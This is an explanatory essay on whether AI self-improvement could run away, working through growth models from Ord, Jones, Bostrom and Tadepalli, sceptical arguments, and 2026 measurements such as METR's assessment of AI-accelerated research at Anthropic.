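### Why these data can't settle the case for machines

None of the people in these studies could think a thousand times as fast as the others, run a thousand copies of themselves or hold a whole library in memory. Someone who had only studied runners might learn how much leg length affects speed, but not how fast a car could go. Yudkowsky therefore has a good answer to Chollet's argument from high-IQ people. It also applies to anyone who extends the rising line found by Brown, Wai and Chabris to a superintelligence.

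Income and status are also poor measures of what intelligence can achieve, because they depend partly on competition. Only 1% of people can be in the top 1% of earners, however able everyone becomes. If a whole population became twice as good at research, it might cure many more diseases without any change in who earned most, or it might run out of problems it could solve by thinking. Comparisons between individuals can't show which would happen.

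### Does AI already have the culture?

The argument from culture is strongest against a machine that has to learn everything for itself. But developers train language models on a large part of what people have written, so the models begin with much of the knowledge that civilisation took thousands of years to accumulate. Developers can also copy a trained system along with everything it has learned.

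In the model at the start of this section, one inventive person added 1% to the group's discoveries. If all 100 members were twice as inventive, discoveries would double. People can't arrange this, but an AI company could replace every member of a team with a copy of the best one. Copying could also greatly shorten each round of learning. At 25 years per generation, humans take a thousand years to pass knowledge on forty times. If AI systems pooled what they learned once a month, forty rounds would take just over three years.

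If accumulated culture explains human success, AI may also be able to become very powerful through large numbers of systems that learn from one another, even if each is no more intelligent than a clever human. This is close to Barak's idea of a larger, faster population.

This arithmetic may give too high an estimate, because copies of one model may think alike. If 100 copies all discover the same technique, the group gains only one technique. Developers could give the copies different training and problems, but nobody knows how much variety this would restore.

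Much useful knowledge also never gets written down. Franklin's men had a well-stocked library but did not know how the Inuit survived in the Arctic. An AI trained on text could similarly lack skills that surgeons, machinists or laboratory technicians learn mainly by watching and practising.

Finally, people building a culture have to sort good ideas from bad ones as well as pass them on. The Inuit could only learn whether a new snow house design worked by living in it through the cold. AI systems can share an idea in moments, but they may have to wait just as long to learn whether it works, as Sosin argued about prototypes and clinical trials.

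Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagree about how long AI would need human civilisation. Chollet thinks software will always be one part of a larger economy, which limits how useful it can become. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that can design proteins to fold into whatever shape it wants, and so can build its own biological machinery. He asks why such an agent would still depend on most of what the human economy produces. That would be a good answer if the agent could learn to design proteins mainly by reasoning from what biologists have already recorded. If it needed years of new laboratory work first, it would depend on human laboratories, suppliers and staff for at least that long.

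## When self-improvement runs away and when it levels off

Copies of an AI system that pool what they learn would matter most if they also worked on improving AI, because each improvement could help produce the next. Progress would speed up or slow down depending on how much each improvement helps. A short equation covers the main possibilities.

### One equation, three outcomes

Let *A* stand for an AI system's capability on some chosen scale. In many recent models of recursive self-improvement, as Ord explains, *A* grows according to this rule:

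rate of improvement = *k* × *A*<sup>*r*</sup>

The number *k* sets the overall speed, and *r* determines how much a more capable system speeds up its own improvement. Doubling *A* doubles the rate of improvement if *r* is 1, less than doubles it if *r* is below 1, and more than doubles it if *r* is above 1.

Small differences in *r* have enormous effects. In this table, *k* is 1 and *A* starts at 1.

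| Time | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

(The formulas for *A* at time *t* are (1 + *t*/5)<sup>5</sup>, *e*<sup>*t*</sup> and 1/(1 − *t*/5)<sup>5</sup>.)

The reason is how long each doubling takes. When *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. When *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. When *r* is 1.2, each takes 13% less time. If the first then takes about 0.65 units of time, the next two take about 0.56 and 0.49, and infinitely many doublings fit into 5 units.

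Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes a real AI would reach infinity. The equation must stop matching reality before then, but it could still describe growth accurately across many factors of ten.

### What determines *r*

Economists have a standard way to describe how research produces new ideas, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. If *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of researchers, then

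rate of improvement = *δ* × *L*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>

Here *δ* (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent *λ* (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort. If *λ* is 0.7, twice as many researchers produce only 1.6 times as much progress. The exponent *β* (beta) is above 0 and reflects how quickly ideas become harder to find.

If the number of researchers stays constant, *r* equals 1 − *β*, which is below 1, so technology can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones attributed technology's steady growth to the growing population, which kept supplying more researchers.

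AI researchers could multiply much faster. If *A* measures how efficiently software uses computing power, then doubling *A* lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The number of researchers becomes *L* = *C* × *A*, where *C* is the amount of computing power. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

rate of improvement = *δ* × *C*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>1+*λ*−*β*</sup>

So *r* is now 1 + *λ* − *β*, and growth accelerates towards a runaway if *λ* is greater than *β*, meaning that the extra researchers add more to progress than the growing difficulty takes away.

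Suppose *λ* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.5. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 1.62, but the remaining problems are harder, which divides the rate by 1.41. The growth rate therefore rises by about 15% with each doubling, and *r* is 1.2. If *β* is 0.9 instead, the harder problems divide the rate by 1.87, so growth slows and *r* is 0.8. These values are illustrative, and estimates of the real ones are rough.

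The calculation assumes that AI does all the research and that the stock of chips stays fixed, so a runaway would be a software intelligence explosion. It also assumes that *λ* and *β* never change. Because *A* measures efficiency, the result is a labour explosion rather than a rise in intelligence. Ord regards this as something like a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

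### Bostrom's eighteen months

Bostrom used a different equation in "The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion", a chapter of *Superintelligence*. In his equation, the rate at which a system improves equals the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement takes.

At first, people supply nearly all the effort. In Bostrom's example, their effort stays constant and the system's capability doubles every 18 months, which requires recalcitrance to halve with each doubling. At the "crossover", the system's own effort matches everyone else's. From then on, total effort rises while recalcitrance keeps falling. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the three after that take about 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. Just under 18 months after the crossover, capability has grown a thousandfold, and at 18 months the equation makes it infinite.

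Most of this speed comes from the assumption about recalcitrance. The next table keeps everything else in the model the same.

| What recalcitrance does after the crossover | Time for capability to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| Halves each time capability doubles | 18 months |
| Stays constant | about 13 years |
| Doubles each time capability doubles | about 2,100 years |

The system works on itself in all three cases, so we can't tell from a feedback loop alone whether to expect an explosion. Bostrom offered his numbers only as an illustration and expected the pattern to break down as the system approached physical limits. Thorstad's objection that Moore's law has taken growing effort to sustain undermines the assumption that recalcitrance was falling.

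The crossover may also be a long way off. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. A commenter on the guide questions Bostrom's suggestion that a new human-level AI could improve quickly by reading the whole internet, because its developers would probably have already used most of the internet to get it to that level.

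### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

When *r* is above 1, growth eventually overtakes every exponential and reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that growth can do the first without the second. Suppose each AI researcher's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another's work. The rate of improvement is then proportional to *A* × log *A*. If *A* starts at 2.7, it can reach 15 after one unit of time, about 1,600 after two and more than 500 million after three, but it never becomes infinite.

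Ray Kurzweil, the futurist best known for predicting a technological singularity, preferred this formula because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

The fact that nothing can become infinite therefore doesn't rule out faster-than-exponential growth. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, argues that it does. The post is right, though, that exponential growth needn't be explosive. A savings account that pays 1% interest a year grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double.

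### Why the length of a round matters

Ord's main correction is that AI improves itself in rounds rather than continuously. Developers train a system, use it to help design the next one, and then have to train that one. The generation time is how long a full round takes.

Suppose each round takes a year and adds *A*<sup>2</sup> to *A*, which starts at 1. At the end of each of the first five years, *A* is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. Under the continuous equation with *r* = 2, *A* would become infinite at the end of the first year. Rounds of fixed length can produce very fast growth but never infinity, because only finitely many fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

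A nuclear reactor shows how much the length of a round can matter. Yudkowsky describes the first one, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each time Fermi pulled a neutron-absorbing rod further out, the number of neutrons rose and levelled off, until each neutron led to more than one new neutron on average. At that point the average was 1.0006, so the number of neutrons took about 1,150 rounds to double. This took two minutes because the reaction relied on the 0.6% of neutrons that were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give an average of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

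An AI's capability could approach infinity by a definite date only if the time per round shrank towards zero. Suppose the first round takes a year and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before. Since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on adds up to 10, infinitely many rounds fit into ten years. In the table, each round also makes the AI 10% more capable, starting from a capability of 1.

| Rounds completed | Length of the latest round | Time left until year ten | Capability |
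|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 months | 3.5 years | 2.6 |
| 20 | 7 weeks | 15 months | 6.7 |
| 50 | 2 days | 19 days | 117 |
| 100 | 16 minutes | 2 hours | 13,781 |

The runaway happens because the rounds keep getting shorter. Even if each round added only 1 to the AI's capability, its capability would still pass every number before year ten.

But the rounds have to shrink quickly enough. If they took a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, they would shrink towards zero, but their total length would eventually pass any number of years. The AI would not reach infinity in a finite time, however much it gained in each round.

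Real rounds probably have a minimum length. If no round in the example could take less than a month, they would stop getting shorter after about nine years. Capability at year ten would be about 23 instead of infinite, but it would still more than triple every year after that. *takeoff speed simple asymptotics in a toy model* describes an AI that makes one breakthrough a day by 20 March and one a second by late on 29 March. If a breakthrough could never take less than a day, this AI would stop speeding up on 20 March.

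The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff suggested in 1985 how each round of improvement might take less time than the last. If AIs did the research that kept Moore's law going, each doubling in chip speed would double the speed of their work. The first doubling might take two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so chip speed would become infinite after four years. Ord objects that each doubling takes more effort than the last and that there are practical limits to how fast anyone can produce a new generation of chips.

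### How an explosion might unfold and end

Ord finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through these phases:

1. Human researchers improve AI at a roughly exponential rate.
2. AI takes over more of the research and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Further improvements run out and capability levels off.

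The minimum time for a round of improvement depends on what researchers are trying to improve. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades, while finding a better way to train models takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but it will probably run out of useful changes soon if the model itself stays the same.

Capability could level off at any of the ceilings Ord lists, several of which may be far below the limits of intelligence itself. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than another program using the same computing power. Training data leaves out much of what people know but can't easily put into words. Resources set a higher limit. A mind that used a whole galaxy might be more intelligent than one that used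 a single star, but our solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars.

Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels. But several of these limits apply only while the AI keeps to one approach. An AI that had reached the limits of neural networks might be intelligent enough to invent a better approach.

### Arguments that self-improvement is bounded

Some sceptics argue that self-improvement is likely to stop early or never take off. In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves proposed a "complexity brake" in response to Kurzweil's prediction that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the then-current rate. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their reply that the brain's structure becomes harder to understand as scientists learn more about it. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t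 Near* summarises the argument that human-level AI needs suitable software, which would have to come from a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to copy brains, or a design from scratch. Allen thought scientists were unlikely to understand the brain in enough detail by 2045.

The complexity brake matters most if AI developers have to understand the brain first, but the developers of language models have made much progress without doing so. In Jones's equation, the brake is a high value of *β*. It prevents a runaway only if *β* is at least as large as *λ*, and evidence that problems get harder doesn't show that *β* is that large.

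In a 2021 essay for *The New Yorker*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared self-improving AI to a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions for a machine. Suppose a programmer writes a new compiler that produces faster programs. An old compiler has to translate it first, so the new one runs slowly. The new compiler can then translate its own code to make itself run faster. Repeating the process doesn't make it any faster, because the same code goes through the same compiler. Further progress requires someone to write a better compiler.

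This comparison shows that a program can work on itself without starting an intelligence explosion. But it applies to AI only if AI would resemble the compiler rather than the programmer. An AI that could write better compilers, or better AI systems, would not have to stop after one round of improvement.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that the theory of computation and the physics of computers both limit self-improving software. For example, no method can determine, for every pair of programs, whether the two always give the same results. An AI therefore can't have a method that always detects whether a change to its own code has broken something. This would block self-improvement only if an AI needed such a guarantee for every change. Human programmers improve software without one, by running tests and proving that particular programs work.

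Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue mathematically that a model trained only to imitate an earlier model's output can at best become a copy of it. If the earlier model assigns a 70% chance to something whose real chance is 60%, a successor that learns perfectly from unlimited samples of its output will also assign 70%.

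A successor trained on a limited number of samples from its predecessor can be worse than that predecessor. In a simple version, each new model learns only from *N* samples of the last one's output. Variety, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, falls by an average of 1/*N* of its current value each round. With 100 samples a round, about 37% of the original variety is left after 100 rounds.

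Outside data can correct the error even if its share of the training shrinks over time, as long as the share doesn't shrink too fast. Suppose outside data makes up half of the training in the first round, a third in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. After 99 rounds only a hundredth of the error is left, so the model's estimate has fallen from 70% to 60.1%. But if the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, at least half of the error always remains, and the estimate never falls below 65%. This happens because the sum of these smaller shares is finite, whereas the sum of the first set grows without limit.

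The outside signal doesn't have to come from people. A Go program can generate all its own games because the rules decide who has won, and a mathematical AI can invent its own proofs if a separate program checks them. An AI researcher could measure whether a new design runs faster. Zenil and colleagues accept that a system can improve in all these ways, and also by building and testing explicit programs, equations or theories, which they say some leading developers' systems already do to some extent. Their argument therefore rules out improvement by pure self-imitation, but few people who expect an intelligence explosion rely on that kind of improvement.

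The argument is more worrying for subjects where there is no reliable test. A chess program can always use the rules of chess to determine who won. An AI that tried to improve at everything would also have to improve its own standards for what counts as better, and its judgments might become more consistent with each other without becoming more accurate.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) found that nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed avoid this problem by studying "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard. They distinguish this from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard. In one study they describe, nine language models revised translations, mainly improving fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in accuracy.

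### Why diminishing returns don't settle the matter

The AI with *r* = 0.8 in the first table has diminishing returns, because doubling its capability less than doubles its rate of improvement, but its capability never levels off. It becomes a thousand times as capable after about 15 units of time, compared with about 7 when *r* is 1.

Returns can also diminish so steeply that the lack of a ceiling hardly matters. In Yudkowsky's argument for an "intelligence fizzle", performance grows only with the logarithm of the work put in. With logarithms to base 2, an AI that does 1,000 units of work scores 9.97. If it reinvests that score as extra work, it reaches 9.98, and further rounds add almost nothing. The score levels off there only because the AI does the original 1,000 units once. If it did another 1,000 every year, its score would rise by one point each time the total work doubled. The score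 would then have no ceiling, but would take about a thousand years to reach 20.

Even when self-improvement levels off, the ceiling may be very high, depending on how large the first gain is and how quickly later gains shrink. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain leads to gains of 5%, 2.5% and so on, and the ceiling is only about 21% above the starting level. The next table shows what happens if the first gain is larger or the gains shrink more slowly.

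| First gain | Final level if each gain is half the last | Final level if each gain is 10% smaller than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 times the start | 2.7 times the start |
| 100% | 4.8 times the start | about 3,500 times the start |

In all four cases, the gains shrink in every round and the process has a ceiling. If it started at the human level, it could end barely above that level or thousands of times higher on whatever scale *A* uses. Knowing that the gains shrink isn't enough to predict which will happen. We would also need to know how large the first gains are and how quickly they shrink.

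AI could change the world very quickly even if its self-improvement never approached infinity. Ord notes that if AI made its own development ten times faster, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

It would also be hard to tell from early measurements which kind of growth was under way. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the growth would be faster than exponential, but it wouldn't have to approach infinity. A process that looked too slow to explode could still speed up later. Ord suggests tracking the generation time as well as the growth rate, and possibly requiring leading AI companies to report how long their training rounds take.

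## What has been measured about AI improving AI

AI self-improvement can sustain itself only if each improvement speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of the next one slows it down. Economists measured how quickly research gets harder in other fields long before AI did any research, and researchers have more recently begun to measure AI research.

### Chips and drugs

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity by dividing a field's rate of progress by its number of researchers. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that pace took about eighteen times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity therefore halved roughly every ten years.

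Drug research shows a similar decline. *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of around eightyfold.

Self-improvement could sustain itself despite these declines in research productivity, because the outcome also depends on how much extra research each improvement makes possible. While chip research effort doubled just over four times, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. If chips had done their own research, and twice the transistors had meant twice the research, research effort would have grown much faster than the difficulty of further improvement.

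Some causes of the decline in drug research may not apply to AI. Scannell and colleagues partly blame more cautious regulators, but a new AI training method doesn't have to go through clinical trials. They also blame the growing stock of good, cheap drugs that any new drug has to beat. AI researchers face a similar problem, because a new method is useful only if it improves on the best existing one. AI researchers have also used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

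### Two conditions for an explosion

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI tried to do the whole calculation for AI. Tadepalli starts from Jones's equation for how research produces ideas, but objects to the usual way of counting researchers, in which only the total amount of research labour matters. That would imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and thinks it equally implausible that enough copies of a weak AI could always replace a strong one.

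The model therefore divides AI research into many tasks and tracks two quantities. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. The stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed, so any runaway progress would come from software alone, which is called a software intelligence explosion.

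If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck, because some tasks still need a human and the tasks complement one another. The next table shows how much research a laboratory could do if AI were infinitely fast at every task it could perform. It uses Tadepalli's main assumption about how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Most research possible, compared with humans alone |
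|---|---|
| 50% | 6 times |
| 90% | about 370 times |
| 99% | about 134,000 times |

If AI becomes more capable but nothing else improves, the laboratory runs short of AI labour instead. Suppose its chips can do as much work as its human staff. Even if AI learned to do every task, the laboratory could at most double its research, because the same chips would have to cover more tasks.

In symbols, let *A* be the level of AI technology. Efficiency grows in proportion to *A*<sup>*η*</sup>, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks in proportion to *A*<sup>−*μ*</sup>. As before, *λ* accounts for duplicated effort and *β* for ideas getting harder to find. The new parameter *σ* lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when work on one task can more easily make up for a lack of work on another. An explosion requires both of these returns to be above 1:

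efficiency return = *λη* / *β*

capability return = *λμ* / ((1 − *σ*)*β*)

The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. The capability return is the same measure for the maximum in the table, which is the amount of research possible with unlimited AI labour. When either return is below 1, each round of progress yields less than the next round requires, and growth eventually slows.

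### An estimate on the edge

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return from recent history. Each year, AI became about 2.5 times as efficient and the research staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. Comparing the two growth rates gives a return of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to observe, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He also estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needed humans. The resulting capability return is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

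Both returns are above 1, but the intervals leave room for either to be below it. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with different plausible values for the six inputs:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on which values one treats as plausible. A more robust result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since its return was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

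The rate of efficiency progress matters most. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Researchers' estimates of this rate differ by more than a factor of ten. Tadepalli averages four estimates, giving half the weight to the one based on prices. The last column shows the efficiency return that each estimate would imply on its own.

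| What researchers measured | Efficiency gain per year | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|
| Price of reaching a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed level | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Only those training improvements that help small and large models equally | 1.09 times | 0.10 |

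A return of 1.07 is so close to the threshold that a different weighting could easily push it below 1.

AI prices fall partly for reasons that would not keep an explosion going with a fixed stock of chips. Chips get cheaper, companies cut their margins, and developers spend more on training a model so that it costs less to run. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold each year. Putting this figure straight into Tadepalli's formula would give an efficiency return of about 3, which would suggest much faster progress, but it would also count those other causes of falling prices as efficiency gains.

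The capability estimate also rests on little data. Tadepalli estimates how much research consists of long tasks from 96 tasks that METR had timed humans doing, only 15 of which took more than four hours. Fitting the pattern to all tasks longer than one hour instead would lower the capability return from 3.45 to about 1.4.

The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which could be one of the largest bottlenecks, and this makes an explosion look more likely than it is. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI research becomes fully automated, and it treats an AI with better judgement than any human researcher as only a more efficient researcher. These two simplifications probably make an explosion look less likely than it is.

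### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Tadepalli had to rely mostly on public data. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which used a company's own records. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the investigation lasted from 12 August to 29 October.

According to METR, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic provided information that included test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. Two of Anthropic's specialists in measuring research speed also met METR's team frequently. Anthropic withheld information in a small number of cases.

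The public version of METR's report relies mainly on an Anthropic index that combines many test scores into one number and is modelled on a public index from Epoch AI. On Anthropic's index, its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was slightly more cautious. It estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

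Anthropic had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae attributes METR's higher figure to newer, unreleased models, so someone looking only at released models could have missed part of the acceleration.

Something other than AI could have caused the faster pace. METR was confident that one alternative, faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, had not occurred. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes METR's guess that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration was due to AI. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times.

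But this was a guess, and METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. New kinds of model can also speed up progress. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of their own speed-up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, those using the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

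Even an accurate estimate of how much AI raises personal productivity would overstate its effect on AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, estimates that AI made engineering work 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Overall progress speeds up less because engineering is only part of researchers' work, their work also depends on computing power for experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs.

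The amount of code is just as hard to interpret. In a July note, METR (2026) considered two explanations for an eightfold increase in code at Anthropic. AI might have made coding at least 23 times as fast, with researchers spending most of the time they saved on other bottlenecks. Or AI might have sped up coding much less, with researchers choosing to write more code because extra code was valuable. Neither explanation implies that research became eight times as fast.

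### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster.

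Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual, and there are some grounds for doing so. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR depends on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they let it use their models for free. METR also criticised Anthropic's public risk report from August for understating the acceleration.

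METR found no sign of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiments or data that would block further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

METR also acknowledged weaknesses in the 1.9 figure. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. The meaning of "twice as fast" also depends on the index's scale. On Epoch AI's public index, every five points correspond to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If Anthropic's index behaves similarly, doubling the yearly gain in points could mean that the time horizon grows sixteenfold each year instead of fourfold.

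### The case that the loop is too weak

METR measured feedback from AI to AI research, but such feedback doesn't necessarily amount to an intelligence explosion. In another July note, METR (2026) complained that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any such feedback, while others reserve the term for feedback of a certain strength.

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but doubts that the process can run away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, September 2026), he estimated that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. This is like a nuclear reactor in which each neutron leads to only 0.1 to 0.2 new ones. An initial burst of 100 neutrons would lead to 11 to 25 more before the reaction died out.

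Naam's best evidence is OpenAI's published data on how its models performed on the company's own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. The longest tasks on which they succeeded 80% of the time took a person roughly 15 minutes. By contrast, METR's tests suggest that a leading model could complete tasks that take a person three hours at the same success rate.

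Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder for AI than METR's tests suggest. He admits that the tasks differ, and the tests do have clearer goals and automatic scoring. But Tadepalli's estimate depends on how fast the horizon grows, so a shorter horizon doesn't by itself refute it. If the horizon for real research were a sixteenth as long but doubled just as often, the capability return would be the same.

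OpenAI's data may also cast doubt on the growth rate. Naam reports that July's results were similar to the average for January to July. If the horizon had doubled every 131 days, July's horizon would have been about 60% longer than the average. The measurements may be too rough to show such a difference, and OpenAI's staff may have given newer models harder tasks of the same length. Still, if the horizon for real research is growing slowly, Tadepalli's capability return is too high.

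Anthropic's data also allow different interpretations. Naam notes that AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the company's research tasks but completes none autonomously. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from the company's data and expects AI to lead its research by mid-2027. Tadepalli's model can't easily resolve the disagreement because it treats each task as either automated or not, while AI now mostly assists.

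Naam also argued that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, is good evidence against this, though it doesn't show that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but emphasise its cost. According to Smith, they found that each unit of AI progress had required more research spending than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely than if ideas stayed equally easy to find, but doesn't rule one out. Ideas get harder to find in all of Tadepalli's simulations, and 49% of them still end in an explosion.

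*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that the more computing power and agents a developer uses on a problem, the more of their work is wasted or repeated. This would mean a low value of *λ* in Jones's equation, and it is a reason to expect only modest gains from running more AI researchers.

### Is AI research like mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI's weakness at research today is little evidence of how capable it will be next year. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

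Patel changed his mind largely because of mathematics. In 2023, language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. He argues that AI has improved this quickly wherever developers could check its answers and let it practise thousands of times, as in programming contests. He thinks AI research has the same features. Much of it consists of trying many fairly easy ideas and combining ideas from neighbouring fields, which AI is already good at.

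Patel also expects a large jump in output once AI reaches the level of the best researchers. He estimates that AI already works about ten times as fast as people. Because it can also work nights and weekends, each AI researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human.

Naam agrees with part of this. He expects superhuman AI in mathematics and some kinds of programming, where machines can practise and check their results without outside help. The disagreement is about whether AI research belongs in the same category.

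It partly does, since a computer can check results in either field. But checking a proof usually takes little computing, while testing a training method can require a large training run, and smaller tests can be misleading. One of the studies behind Tadepalli's estimates examined efficiency gains of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefits depended on scale. An AI that tested those changes only on small models would have missed most of their value.

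Patel's argument is therefore strongest for improvements that researchers can test with little computing power, such as faster code for running a model. Working 50 times as fast would help an AI much less in developing methods that improve only large models, unless it also had far more computing power for experiments or could predict the results of large runs from small ones.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) accepts that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful in ordinary jobs. They could still become excellent AI researchers if practice on checkable problems is enough. OpenAI's data on its own research tasks suggest that such practice was not enough as of July 2026, but the history of AI in mathematics is a good reason not to assume that this will last.

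### How the pace can double while returns diminish

METR's finding that progress has doubled in speed is compatible with Garicano and Imas's finding that each step of progress takes more research work than the last. Suppose the first step takes 1 unit of research work, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and so on.

| Year | Research work done | Steps of progress | Average work per step |
|---|---|---|---|
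| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 2 | 12 |
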